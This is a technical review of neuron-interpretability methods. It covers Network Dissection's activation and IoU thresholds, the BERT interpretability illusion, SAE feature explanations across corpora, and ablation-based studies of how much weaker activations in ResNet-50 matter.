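The procedure uses two thresholds, one on activations (the top 0.5%) and one on IoU (0.04). Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU threshold changes the number of detectors in each network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This result provides no evidence about the effect of the activation threshold, because all the IoU values they compared were computed from masks of the top 0.5%.

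The activation cut also puts a ceiling on the IoU. Let m be the share of pixels in the mask and c the share that the concept covers. If the concept is larger than the mask, the best possible result is a mask that lies entirely inside the concept. The overlap is then m and the area they jointly cover is c, so

highest possible IoU = m/c = 0.005/c.

For this to exceed 0.04, c must be below 0.005/0.04, or 12.5%. A unit therefore cannot count as a detector of a concept that covers more of the images than that, however closely its activation follows the concept. For concepts smaller than the mask, the ceiling is c/m, which also excludes any concept that covers less than 0.02% of the images.

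A mask's IoU is I/(m + c − I), where I is the overlap, so it exceeds 0.04 only when I is greater than 0.04(m + c)/1.04.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | cannot pass |
| 25% | 0.02 | cannot pass |

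Suppose snow covers 20% of all pixels and a unit's activation rises exactly in line with the amount of snow. The unit's mask lies entirely on snow, but its IoU is 0.025, so it doesn't count as a detector. Another unit can count as a detector of a concept that covers 0.5% of pixels even if 92% of its mask lies elsewhere. (An overlap of 8% is still about 15 times what chance would give.)

These limits are approximate. Bau and colleagues calculate each IoU only on images that have at least one label from the concept's category, so m and c should be shares of the area of those images. If a unit responds mainly to textures, its mask might cover 2% of the area of images with texture labels, which would raise the limit from 12.5% to 50%. Enlarging the grid after setting the cut can also make the mask slightly larger or smaller than 0.5%. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this by applying the cut before enlarging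 the grid.

The limit is close to exact for colours, because every pixel in Broden is labelled with one of eleven colours. Each colour therefore covers 9% of the pixels on average. For a colour that covers 9%, at least 74% of a unit's mask must lie on the colour for the unit to pass. No unit can pass if the colour covers more than 12.5%.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben objects that 0.04 is surprisingly low, that Bau and colleagues do not explain it, and that even their best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.30. These low values are partly due to the small mask, which limits how high the IoU can be. An IoU of 0.04 is at least eight times what a randomly placed mask covering 0.5% of pixels would score, and it is two-fifths of the maximum for a concept that covers 5% of pixels.

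However, other measurements suggest that many labels do fit poorly. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) applied Network Dissection to the last layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. On average, only 14% of a unit's mask lay on the concept chosen for it. Even a small mask can lie entirely on a large concept, so mask size can't explain this low figure in the same way.

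### Moving the activation cut

Zhou, Bau and colleagues, the original team, did vary the activation threshold in a longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They relabelled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet using masks that kept from the top 0.25% to the top 4% of activations. Thresholds stricter than the top 0.5% produced fewer object labels. With looser thresholds, or no threshold, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. At a strict threshold, one example unit detects paintings and another detects horses, but at a loose threshold the best label for both is the colour brown.

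Network Dissection keeps only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations, to find the most specific concept that the unit responds to. That goal is sensible, but the resulting label, such as "horse", describes the unit's strongest activations and may describe the rest poorly.

The change of label may mean that the unit responds moderately to brown things and strongly to horses, but the arithmetic of IoU could also produce it. Suppose that brown covers 15% of pixels and horses cover 0.3%. If the mask covers 0.5% of pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.03 for brown and 0.60 for horses. If the mask covers 4%, it is 0.27 for brown and 0.075 for horses. A lower threshold therefore favours brown even if the unit's activation has the same relation to both concepts throughout its range.

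La Rosa and colleagues considered this explanation after finding a similar pattern in 100 units. As they lowered the threshold, colours became more common and objects less common. They argue that mask size cannot be the whole explanation, because colours and objects have similar average areas but changed in opposite directions. This argument seems weak if those areas are averages within an image, because IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset, and in Broden a typical colour appears in 59,250 images, compared with 491 for a typical object.

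Their other argument is better. They compared masks made from a unit's highest activations with masks of the same size made from its lowest activations, and the two sets produced different kinds of labels. Mask size cannot explain that difference, so the level of activation must matter too.

### Five ranges instead of one

Network Dissection gives each unit a single concept, which is too simple for a unit that responds to both rivers and swimming pools. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas proposed Compositional Explanations, which describes a unit with a logical formula such as "(river OR pool) AND NOT boat". The search starts with the best single concepts and adds one concept at a time, keeping only the most promising formulas at each step. Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5% cut, so their formulas also describe only a unit's strongest activations.

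La Rosa and colleagues extended this method to the full range of activations in Clustered Compositional Explanations. K-means clustering divides each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges. Each range gets a mask, which marks where the activation falls within that range, and a formula of up to three concepts. This still binarizes the activations, since differences within a range disappear, but it shows whether a unit's weaker activations have the same meaning as its strongest ones. Using 10 or 15 ranges instead of five added little, as fewer than about 30% of the labels were new.

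Two units from ResNet18 illustrate this finding. Unit 455 responds to streets, and its labels describe more specific street settings as the activation rises. A mask of its top activations gives a reasonable, if narrow, idea of what the unit does. For unit 368, the labels in different activation ranges include windmills, closets and amusement parks, and someone who looked only at the top range would have no reason to suspect the other labels.

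La Rosa and colleagues call the first pattern progressive specialization and observed it in layers that use the rectified linear function (ReLU). They also noticed that weaker activations tend to surround the objects that stronger ones cover. Some of this may be an artefact of enlarging a coarse grid, which creates a band of intermediate values around every peak, and that band will fall on whatever surrounds the object.

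One of their results supports using a cut. Many of the lowest ranges received vague labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". To find out whether these labels meant anything, La Rosa and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks, whose activations have no learned meaning. Every range received labels of this kind, so they seem to be what the search returns when there is no real pattern to find. The researchers call them default labels. In trained networks, they were common only in certain ranges:

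| Range | Default labels in ResNet18 (with ReLU) | Default labels in DenseNet161 (without ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

For ResNet18, ignoring the lowest activation range loses almost nothing that these concepts could describe. But the table supports a much lower threshold than one that keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, because ranges 3 and 4 almost never received default labels and most units had a more specific label even in range 2.

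DenseNet161 is different because the layer they examined can output negative values. Its default labels are concentrated in the middle of the range, where activations are close to zero. Strongly negative activations received specific labels as often as strongly positive ones, but a mask of the top 0.5% excludes all the negative ones. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found fewer unique detectors in DenseNet than in ResNet, if they measured the same outputs.

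The comparison with untrained networks was necessary because IoU alone would have been misleading. The average IoU was 0.27 in ResNet18's lowest range and 0.09 in its highest, so the least meaningful labels had the best scores. Large masks overlap a lot by chance. For example, two unrelated masks that each cover half of the pixels have an IoU of 0.33.

The network may still use an activation that has only a default label. When La Rosa and colleagues masked out the lowest range, 9.7% of the network's predictions changed. Masking out any one of the other four ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. These are similar to the 12.9% for the top 0.5% of activations, so the network evidently uses the rest of the range too. But the top 0.5% is a very small group, and the lower ranges probably contain many more activations, so the strongest activations may well matter most individually.

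Mu and Andreas had classed 31% of units as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated concepts, based on the units' top activations. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five activation ranges, they classed about 85% as polysemantic. They warn that these judgments are subjective and the numbers only indicative.

Some increase is also to be expected, because a unit counts as polysemantic if any of its labels are unrelated, and five ranges provide more opportunities for this than one. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, the share of units with at least one such range would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Real ranges are not independent, and labels can also be unrelated across ranges, so the close match with the observed 85% is partly luck. If other raters would agree with the judgments, the increase shows that a unit with one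 clear meaning at its strongest activations often has other meanings at weaker ones, but not that weaker activations are more mixed than strong ones.

### The rotation experiment

The best-known finding from Network Dissection concerns whether single units deserve special attention. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier reported that they do not, because the images that most strongly activated random weighted combinations of units seemed as coherent as those that most strongly activated single units.

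Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A rotation replaces the units with 256 weighted sums of them, just as someone could describe a position on a map by its distances north-east and south-east instead of north and east. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original values. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If single units were no more interpretable than other combinations of units, the rotated layer would have had detectors for different concepts but roughly the same number of them.

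Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, trained on different datasets, and the number of detectors dropped in both. They also retrained the later layers of one network on rotated activations, and it reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. Losing detectors therefore made almost no difference to how well the network could do its task.

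The disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues may come partly from how much of the activation range each team examined. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated unit whose top images consistently contain heads. But its IoU over the whole dataset, computed from a mask of its top 0.5% of activations, is lower than that of the best original unit, which could not be seen from a handful of top images.

The finding doesn't hold for every network. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the experiment on three networks with the same thresholds of 0.5% and 0.04. Rotation again reduced the share of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50. The share stayed level in a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU at the output of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there.

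They suggest that ReLU makes single units special because it acts on each unit separately. If the units are reordered or multiplied by positive numbers before the ReLU, the next layer can compensate exactly, but it can't do so for a general rotation. Without the ReLU, the next layer can compensate for any rotation, so concepts are less likely to line up with single units.

The thresholds may also have influenced these results. Both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units even before rotation. Their concepts may be spread over many units, as Godfrey and colleagues' explanation implies. But the units in these networks can have negative activations, and the DenseNet161 results suggest that a mask of the top 0.5% of activations may miss much of what such units respond to.

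A similar problem affects the original experiment, since rotated units can take negative values even when the original ones cannot. But this cannot explain the whole drop in unique detectors. Reversing the sign of every unit in a random rotation gives another rotation that is equally likely, so the lowest 0.5% of activations should yield, on average, as many unique detectors as the highest 0.5%. Counting both ends could therefore at most double the number, from 20% of the original layer's count to 40%.

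Because units must pass an IoU cut to count as detectors, an 80% drop in unique detectors can come from a smaller drop in how well units match concepts. When La Rosa and colleagues applied Network Dissection to 50 AlexNet units, the average IoU was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so many units were close to the 0.04 cut. If such scores were normally distributed, 31% of units would pass. Lowering every score by 0.01, a third of the average, would reduce this to 16%, removing about half of the detectors.

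Some evidence on single units does come from graded activations. Fong and Vedaldi compared the best single unit for each concept with a weighted combination of all the units in the layer. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 76% of concepts at outlining the concept from binarized activations, and for 88% at deciding whether an image contained the concept from each unit's unthresholded average activation. Most concepts therefore seem to involve several units, with or without binarizing. This is compatible with the rotation finding, because a single unit can match a concept better than a random combination but worse than the best combination.

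A direct test would rotate the layer and measure how well the graded activations separate pixels inside a concept from pixels outside it. In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) developed an alternative to counting detectors, the area under the inspectability curve. Layers they designed to align with concepts scored up to six times higher on this measure than ordinary layers, but that comparison doesn't measure the effect of rotating an ordinary layer. Bau, Zhou, Godfrey and their colleagues all used the 0.5% cut in their rotation experiments, so those experiments don't show how large the drop would be with graded activations.

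## A BERT neuron read from its ten strongest sentences

Researchers who study language models often keep far less than the top 0.5% of activations that Network Dissection uses. They read the ten or twenty texts that activate a unit most strongly and look for something the texts have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They found that a neuron in BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, could seem to have a different meaning in each collection of text (corpus) they tried.

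The main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a corpus of Quora questions, it responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these corpora would have had a clear explanation and no reason to doubt it.

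### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from the question-answering dataset QNLI, 203,736 other sentences from Wikipedia and 198,085 sentences from novels. BERT places a special marker before each sentence, and the last layer's output at that marker is a list of 768 numbers that researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. Each number is the activation of one neuron. Most lie between −1 and 1, so these neurons have no obvious "off" state.

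For comparison, the researchers also ranked sentences along random directions, which are random weighted sums of all 768 neurons, and drew some sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators examined each set and recorded any pattern that at least three of the ten sentences shared. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether the set was random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
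|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Some of this variety may come from within a single corpus, because one set of sentences could have several patterns.

Shi, Li and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), that the study gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the true difference between neurons and random directions could be about 20 percentage points either way. The gap between both of these and random sentences is much too large to be chance. Arbitrary mixtures of neurons produce convincing patterns in their top ten sentences about as often as single neurons do, so such a pattern is poor evidence that a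 neuron means anything in particular.

This matches what Szegedy and colleagues reported for image networks, but not the result of the rotation experiment on AlexNet. Unlike AlexNet's units, BERT's final outputs don't pass through a ReLU.

### How a top-ten list hides the change of corpus

Neuron 221 seemed to change meaning because the researchers changed the corpus. But they also kept only ten sentences from each corpus, which made it impossible to see what effect the change had.

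Sentences from the four corpora occupy different regions of BERT's output space. A linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from using its 768 output values. The top ten sentences in each corpus come from the edge of that corpus's region, and the edges of two regions may have little in common.

A top-ten list also sets a different activation cutoff in each corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top-ten activation ranges between every pair of corpora, and only 38% of the pairs of ranges overlapped. They cite this figure to show that sentences with similar activations can have unrelated content. In the other 62% of comparisons, every top-ten sentence in one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other corpus did.

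Differences in corpus size probably don't explain this. If a neuron had the same bell-shaped distribution in every corpus, its top ten activations would typically run from about 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest corpus and from 3.9 to 4.5 in the largest. These ranges overlap, so the distributions must often differ between corpora.

Suppose a neuron's top ten activations are between 0.8 and 0.9 for Quora questions about songs, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for Wikipedia sentences with dates. The neuron may respond strongly to songs and moderately to dates in both corpora, or its relation to content may depend on the corpus. To find out, a researcher would need to read Quora questions with activations between 0.5 and 0.6, but a top-ten list leaves them out, like an extreme groups design that keeps only the top group. If the two ranges overlapped, the lists would at least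 show sentences with similar activations from both corpora, but a reader who sees only the sentences can't tell whether the ranges overlap.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. Moving along it from any starting point leads to more sentences with the concept.
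- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept is just a cluster of similar sentences. For example, sentences about mathematics may be close together even if no direction leads steadily towards more mathematics.

The researchers suspected that annotators were mostly noticing local concepts. Ten top sentences from the same cluster will resemble one another even if the neuron has nothing to do with their shared topic. To test this, they compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. The two sets of similarities overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than when they hadn't (0.010). The difference was clear overall but statistically significant in only two of the four corpora individually. The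 test alone can't distinguish a local concept from a global one, but a global concept is ruled out for directions whose apparent meaning changed between corpora.

Unusual sentences also fill many places in the top-ten lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the places, presumably because a sentence far from the rest is likely to have an extreme value on many neurons. But the illusion remained after the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and even 10%, so outliers aren't the main cause.

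The six annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns. The number they each reported per direction ranged from fewer than 0.6 to 1.6.

### Counting words across the full range

In the same study, Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a check that uses every sentence. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted how often a given word appeared in each. They call the relation between word and neuron monotonic if the count rises at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or falls at every step. In the Quora corpus, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased. They tested all 768 neurons with the 915 words or word pieces that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus, about 703,000 pairs.

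Five distinct counts can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways, and only two of these are monotonic. If a neuron had no relation to a word and every order were equally likely, 2/120, or 1.7%, of neuron-word pairs would pass by chance. The chance of passing in all of n independent corpora would be (2/120)^n.

| Corpora in which the pair is monotonic | Pairs that pass | Pairs that pass in the same direction | Expected to pass by chance |
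|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6% | – | 1.7% |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 5.9–10.7% | 0.03% |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 2.4–3.7% | 0.0005% |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.6% | below 0.00001% |

The ranges cover the different choices of corpora. QNLI and the other Wikipedia corpus agree best, as one would expect from their common source.

Within a single corpus, BERT's neurons have graded relations to many words, which a top-ten list cannot show. But most of these relations don't hold in other corpora. Of the neuron-word pairs that were monotonic in the novels, 27% to 37% were also monotonic in another corpus, depending on which one. A researcher who used the full range of activations but only one corpus could therefore still have mistaken a relation specific to that corpus for a general one.

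Some relations do seem to be global. About 1.6% of pairs have the same trend in all four corpora, roughly 25 times the 0.06% that the single-corpus rates would imply if trends were independent across corpora. The words involved are mostly very common, such as "can", "is" and "she", along with the quotation mark. Because the test counts words without adjusting for sentence length, some of these neurons may just respond to sentence length.

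The decline from around 27% to 1.9% probably exaggerates how much depends on the corpus, because the monotonicity test is itself a yes-or-no cut. If a word appears 100 times, each group contains about 20 occurrences, give or take 4, so chance can easily break a weak trend. If a trend existed in all four corpora but the test detected it only half the time in each, it would pass in all four just 6% of the time. About a fifth of the pairs that pass in both the novels and QNLI do so in opposite directions, which low power explains less naturally.

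### Checking explanations against new inputs

An obvious remedy is to treat an explanation from the top examples as a guess and test it on new inputs. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for image networks in three steps:

1. Select: keep a neuron if the 99th percentile of its activations is at least a certain multiple of the median, and take its 20 most strongly activating images.
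2. Hypothesize: crop these images to the regions that activate the neuron, group similar crops and use an image-text model to find two concepts for each group.
3. Verify: generate new images of each concept and measure how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did.

One neuron's top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The method rejected the beard concept because only 26% of the generated beard images passed the cutoff, compared with 98% of the coat images.

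For a ResNet-50, the average share of generated images that passed was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method they tested. Part of this gain comes from discarding every concept that scores below the initial average and then averaging the rest, which is bound to give a higher number. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this step alone would raise the average from 50% to 75%. Without the verification step, their method averaged 73%, which is probably fairer to compare with 58%.

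The selection cutoff hardly affected the results. As Ji and colleagues raised the required multiple from 4 to 12, the average stayed between 85.6% and 86.3%, although removing the selection step lowered it to 77.9%. They think the most informative images survive at every setting. However, they didn't vary the number of top images or the 99% threshold for a strong response. Verification can also show that curly coats activate a neuron, but not that nothing else does, so a neuron like 221 might pass verification for songs, dates and pockets separately.

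### Do the top examples of SAE features agree across corpora?

Researchers still explain SAE features from top-ten lists. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), language models write each explanation from the ten text sequences that activate a feature most strongly. Other researchers now sample more widely. *DECODE* (2026), for example, uses five examples from each of four ranges of activation strength.

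Sampling beyond the strongest examples can change the explanation. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest examples concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concern international conflict more broadly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) included a test in which all the texts activated the same feature, and the task was to pick out the one from a different tenth of its activation range. Accuracy was near chance for neighbouring tenths and rose for more distant ones, which suggests that content often shifts gradually with activation.

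A corpus can also lack some of the inputs that activate a feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) examined a feature with 45 examples on Neuronpedia, a website that stores such data, and most of them showed the English word "the". Testing the model's whole vocabulary revealed 22 other tokens that activated the feature, including "inthe" and the Italian "nei" ("in the"), none of which appeared in the 45 examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a case similar to neuron 221. The existing explanation of one feature was "third-person singular verbs", but new texts written to fit that explanation did not activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

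Resampling the same corpus would not reveal such problems. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) repeated the labelling of image neurons on 100 random resamples of one dataset and found that Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's. This measures how much a label depends on which images happen to be drawn from that dataset. Neuron 221 would probably have seemed to be about songs in all of a hundred resamples of Quora questions.

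Tests across different corpora have given more encouraging results for SAE features, though the tests are less demanding. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) used each feature's 60 strongest activations to measure how widely its response depends on the preceding text. It ranked 2,000 features by this measure on Wikipedia text, maths problems and computer code. Rankings from different corpora correlated at 0.85 to 0.92 in an early layer and 0.71 to 0.73 in a later one. But this doesn't show that a feature's meaning stays the same across corpora, because two features can depend on equally long stretches of text and have nothing else in common.

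Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested meaning more directly. They trained SAEs on one medical corpus and described the features from the texts that activated them. They then checked whether the descriptions could predict which texts in five other corpora would activate the same features. They conclude that the descriptions transfer, but all six corpora are medical and two of the five new ones are close to the original in style, so they differ much less than Quora questions and novels do. The predictions also covered only whether a feature would be active, not how strongly.

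## ResNet-50 neurons outside their strongest activations

Describing only a neuron's strongest activations may be enough if the network makes little use of the weaker ones. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether this is the case in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They ablated each channel in turn, setting its activation to zero, and measured how the network's answers changed on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes.

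### How much of the effect comes from the top images

For each image x, let A(x) be 1 if the ablation turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Let L(x) be the increase in the network's loss, which is higher the less probability the network gives to the correct class. The channel's impact on the image is

I(x) = ½ × (A(x) / number of correct answers before ablation + L(x) / total loss before ablation).

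A positive impact means that the channel helps the network with that image. Oikarinen and Weng rank the images by the channel's average activation and define

Top Impact(β) = sum of |I(x)| over the top share β of images / sum of |I(x)| over all images.

If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal β. Averaged over all channels, the top 0.03% of images account for 0.26% of the effect, the top 0.2% for 1.5%, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%. MILAN, which trains a network to write descriptions of neurons, uses a neuron's top 15 images, or 0.03% of this collection, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, or 0.2%.

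Subtracting each figure from the next gives the effect within each band of activation:

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of the total effect | Effect per image (average = 1) | Same, first convolution | Same, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 | 1.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.03% to 0.2% | 1.3% | 7.4 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 8.7% | 4.8 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 2% to 10% | 21% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
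| 10% to 50% | 46% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Bottom half | 23% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

An image in the top 0.03% contributes over eight times as much to the channel's effect as the average image, and about 19 times as much as one in the bottom half. Someone with time for only 15 images is right to choose them from the top 0.03%, but there are so few images in that group that this leaves 99.7% of the channel's effect unexamined.

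The average is consistent with a few channels acting almost entirely on their top images, but not many. Since no share is negative, at most 3% of channels can have at least half of their effect in the top 0.2% of images. For the top 2% of images, the limit is 20% of channels, so there could still be many neurons whose effect is mostly limited to one fairly common concept.

The averages look much like those of a purely graded unit. Setting an activation of x to zero removes x from the next layer's input. If the effect on the output is proportional to x and activations follow an exponential distribution, the fraction β of images with the strongest activations accounts for β(1 − ln β) of the total effect, or 0.27%, 1.4%, 33% and 85% for the four shares above. The close match is probably partly luck, but it suggests that strong activations matter more because they are larger, not because the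 neuron has entered a separate "on" state.

### What the absolute values count

Top Impact sums absolute values, so an image counts the same whether the channel helps or hurts, and small random changes add up. Suppose a channel detects snow in 1% of images and improves the result by 1 unit on each. On the other 99%, removing it shifts the result by 0.02 units, up or down at random. The snow images account for 34% of the summed absolute effect. They would account for almost all of the sum if the values were signed, because the random shifts would cancel out, and for 96% if the values were squared.

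None of these sums is the single correct one. The small shifts are real effects of the ablation, and a signed sum would also cancel the effects of a neuron that reliably helps with huskies and hurts with wolves. But a low Top Impact could come from either a neuron with many minor roles or one with a single role and a lot of jitter. La Rosa and colleagues found specific labels in the middle activation ranges of a similar network's units, which suggests that weaker activations aren't all jitter.

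Accuracy, which makes up half of the measure, is itself binary because each image is marked right or wrong. Removing one channel rarely changes the network's top prediction, and when it does, the top two classes usually had nearly equal scores beforehand. The accuracy half therefore depends on a few borderline images.

Replacing activations with zero could also inflate the effect of ordinary images. If a channel always outputs 3, it carries no information about the image, but setting it to zero still disturbs the network on every image. Replacing activations with their average avoids this. In the exponential example, using the average would lower the top 10% of images' share of the effect only from 33% to 31%, but it would raise the bottom half's share from 15% to 47%, because unusually low activations would also count as departures from the average. The finding that the top images account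 for a small share of the effect therefore seems fairly safe, but the split between middling and weak activations depends on the method.

### Predicting activation with a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron with a formula such as "2 × dog + 1 × pet", which they call a linear explanation. It predicts the activation, without binarizing it, by multiplying the probability that each concept is present by a weight and adding the results.

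The probabilities come either from the dataset's own labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image. With SigLIP there are 8,438 candidate concepts, so the method has to choose a few of them. It does so in two stages:

1. Sparse regression: on 70% of the images, find the weights w that minimise the squared prediction error plus λ × (0.99 × Σ|w| + 0.005 × Σw²). The penalty on absolute values pushes most weights to zero.
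2. Greedy search: take the ten unused concepts with the largest weights, try adding each to the explanation, and keep the one that most improves the correlation on a separate 10% of images. Repeat until there are ten concepts or the improvement falls below 0.02.

The search mainly helps set the length of each explanation. With SigLIP, taking the five concepts with the largest weights gave the same average score as the search.

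To test the explanations, Oikarinen and Weng used a second SigLIP model to predict activations on the remaining 20% of images. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the real activations, and by how much the network's loss changed when the predicted activations replaced the real ones. On the second score, 1 means the loss didn't change, and 0 means the predictions did no better than always using the neuron's average activation.

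| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanation, dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

Even the best method explains only about 14% of the variance in activation (0.38²). Its low ablation score follows from this if the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation. A correlation of 0.38 then leaves √(1 − 0.38²), or 93%, of the change in loss caused by replacing the activation with its average, which gives a score of about 0.07. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short description.

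The comparison favours linear explanations in some ways. They combine nearly five concepts on average, while each rival supplies one description, and the rivals were designed to describe top activations. The number of concepts doesn't fully explain the result, because in a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) linear explanations averaged fewer than two concepts and still scored 0.35, against 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect. Using related models to write and test the explanations also helped. With a CLIP model as the tester, the best score for linear explanations fell to 0.30, which still beat the rivals. Linear explanations also did best overall when Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had people judge which images contained each concept.

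Even when an explanation is fitted to the whole range of activations, squared error and correlation give more weight to large deviations. If activations are exponentially distributed, the top 10% of images account for 63% of the variance, which is about twice their share of the measured effect. A linear explanation can therefore score fairly well while describing weak activations poorly.

### Neuron 136

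Neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations, and its linear explanation begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". At lower activations, many of the images show dogs and similar animals, which the methods that use only top activations missed. Neuron 140, by contrast, responds to birds across its activation range, with different kinds of bird at different strengths.

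Oikarinen and Weng conclude that neuron 136 has two distinct roles. It may instead respond only to snow, which often appears in photographs of some dogs, such as huskies. As with snow and mountains earlier, a researcher testing this would need to control for the amount of snow, not just its presence, or show the network dogs without any snow.

The chart behind this example also uses thresholds. It divides the range from zero to the maximum activation into eight bands of equal width and shows which classes appear in each. The top bands contain far fewer images than the bottom ones, so a band that looks prominent in the chart may represent only a few images.

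### Can people predict weaker activations?

People also find weaker activations harder to predict. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed crowd workers nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new images activated it more. Across 767 units in nine networks, workers were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and larger networks were no easier to understand than a much older one.

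In this version, both the examples and the new images came from the extremes of each unit's activations. The strongly activating examples came from the top 180 of well over a million images, and the strongly activating new image came from the next 20. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the test on two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned images. They kept the same examples but took the new images from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile and from the matching percentiles at the low end.

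Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and further at lower percentiles. When the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, accuracy fell almost to chance at the 99th percentile. Activations at that percentile are still strong by most standards, although more than 10,000 real images activate the unit more strongly.

Some decline is inevitable because the two new images are closer together in activation. If activations are normally distributed and a worker's judgement equals the true activation plus a fixed amount of noise, a worker who is right 80% of the time at the extremes would be right 71% of the time at the 99th percentile, 65% at the 95th and 60% at the 85th, even with no change in what the unit responds to. The drop therefore shows that top examples are a poor guide to the rest of the range, but it shows less clearly that weaker activations have different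 meanings. The units people understood best at the extremes did not reliably remain the easiest in the harder tests, which is better evidence for a change of meaning.

Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit's highest activations formed a separate cluster, examples from that cluster would reveal little about its other activations. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, which counts against two-state activations in these networks. A unit with this distribution can still respond to different things at different levels, such as skiers at its highest activations and dogs at lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful link between how rarely a unit was active and how easy it was to understand.

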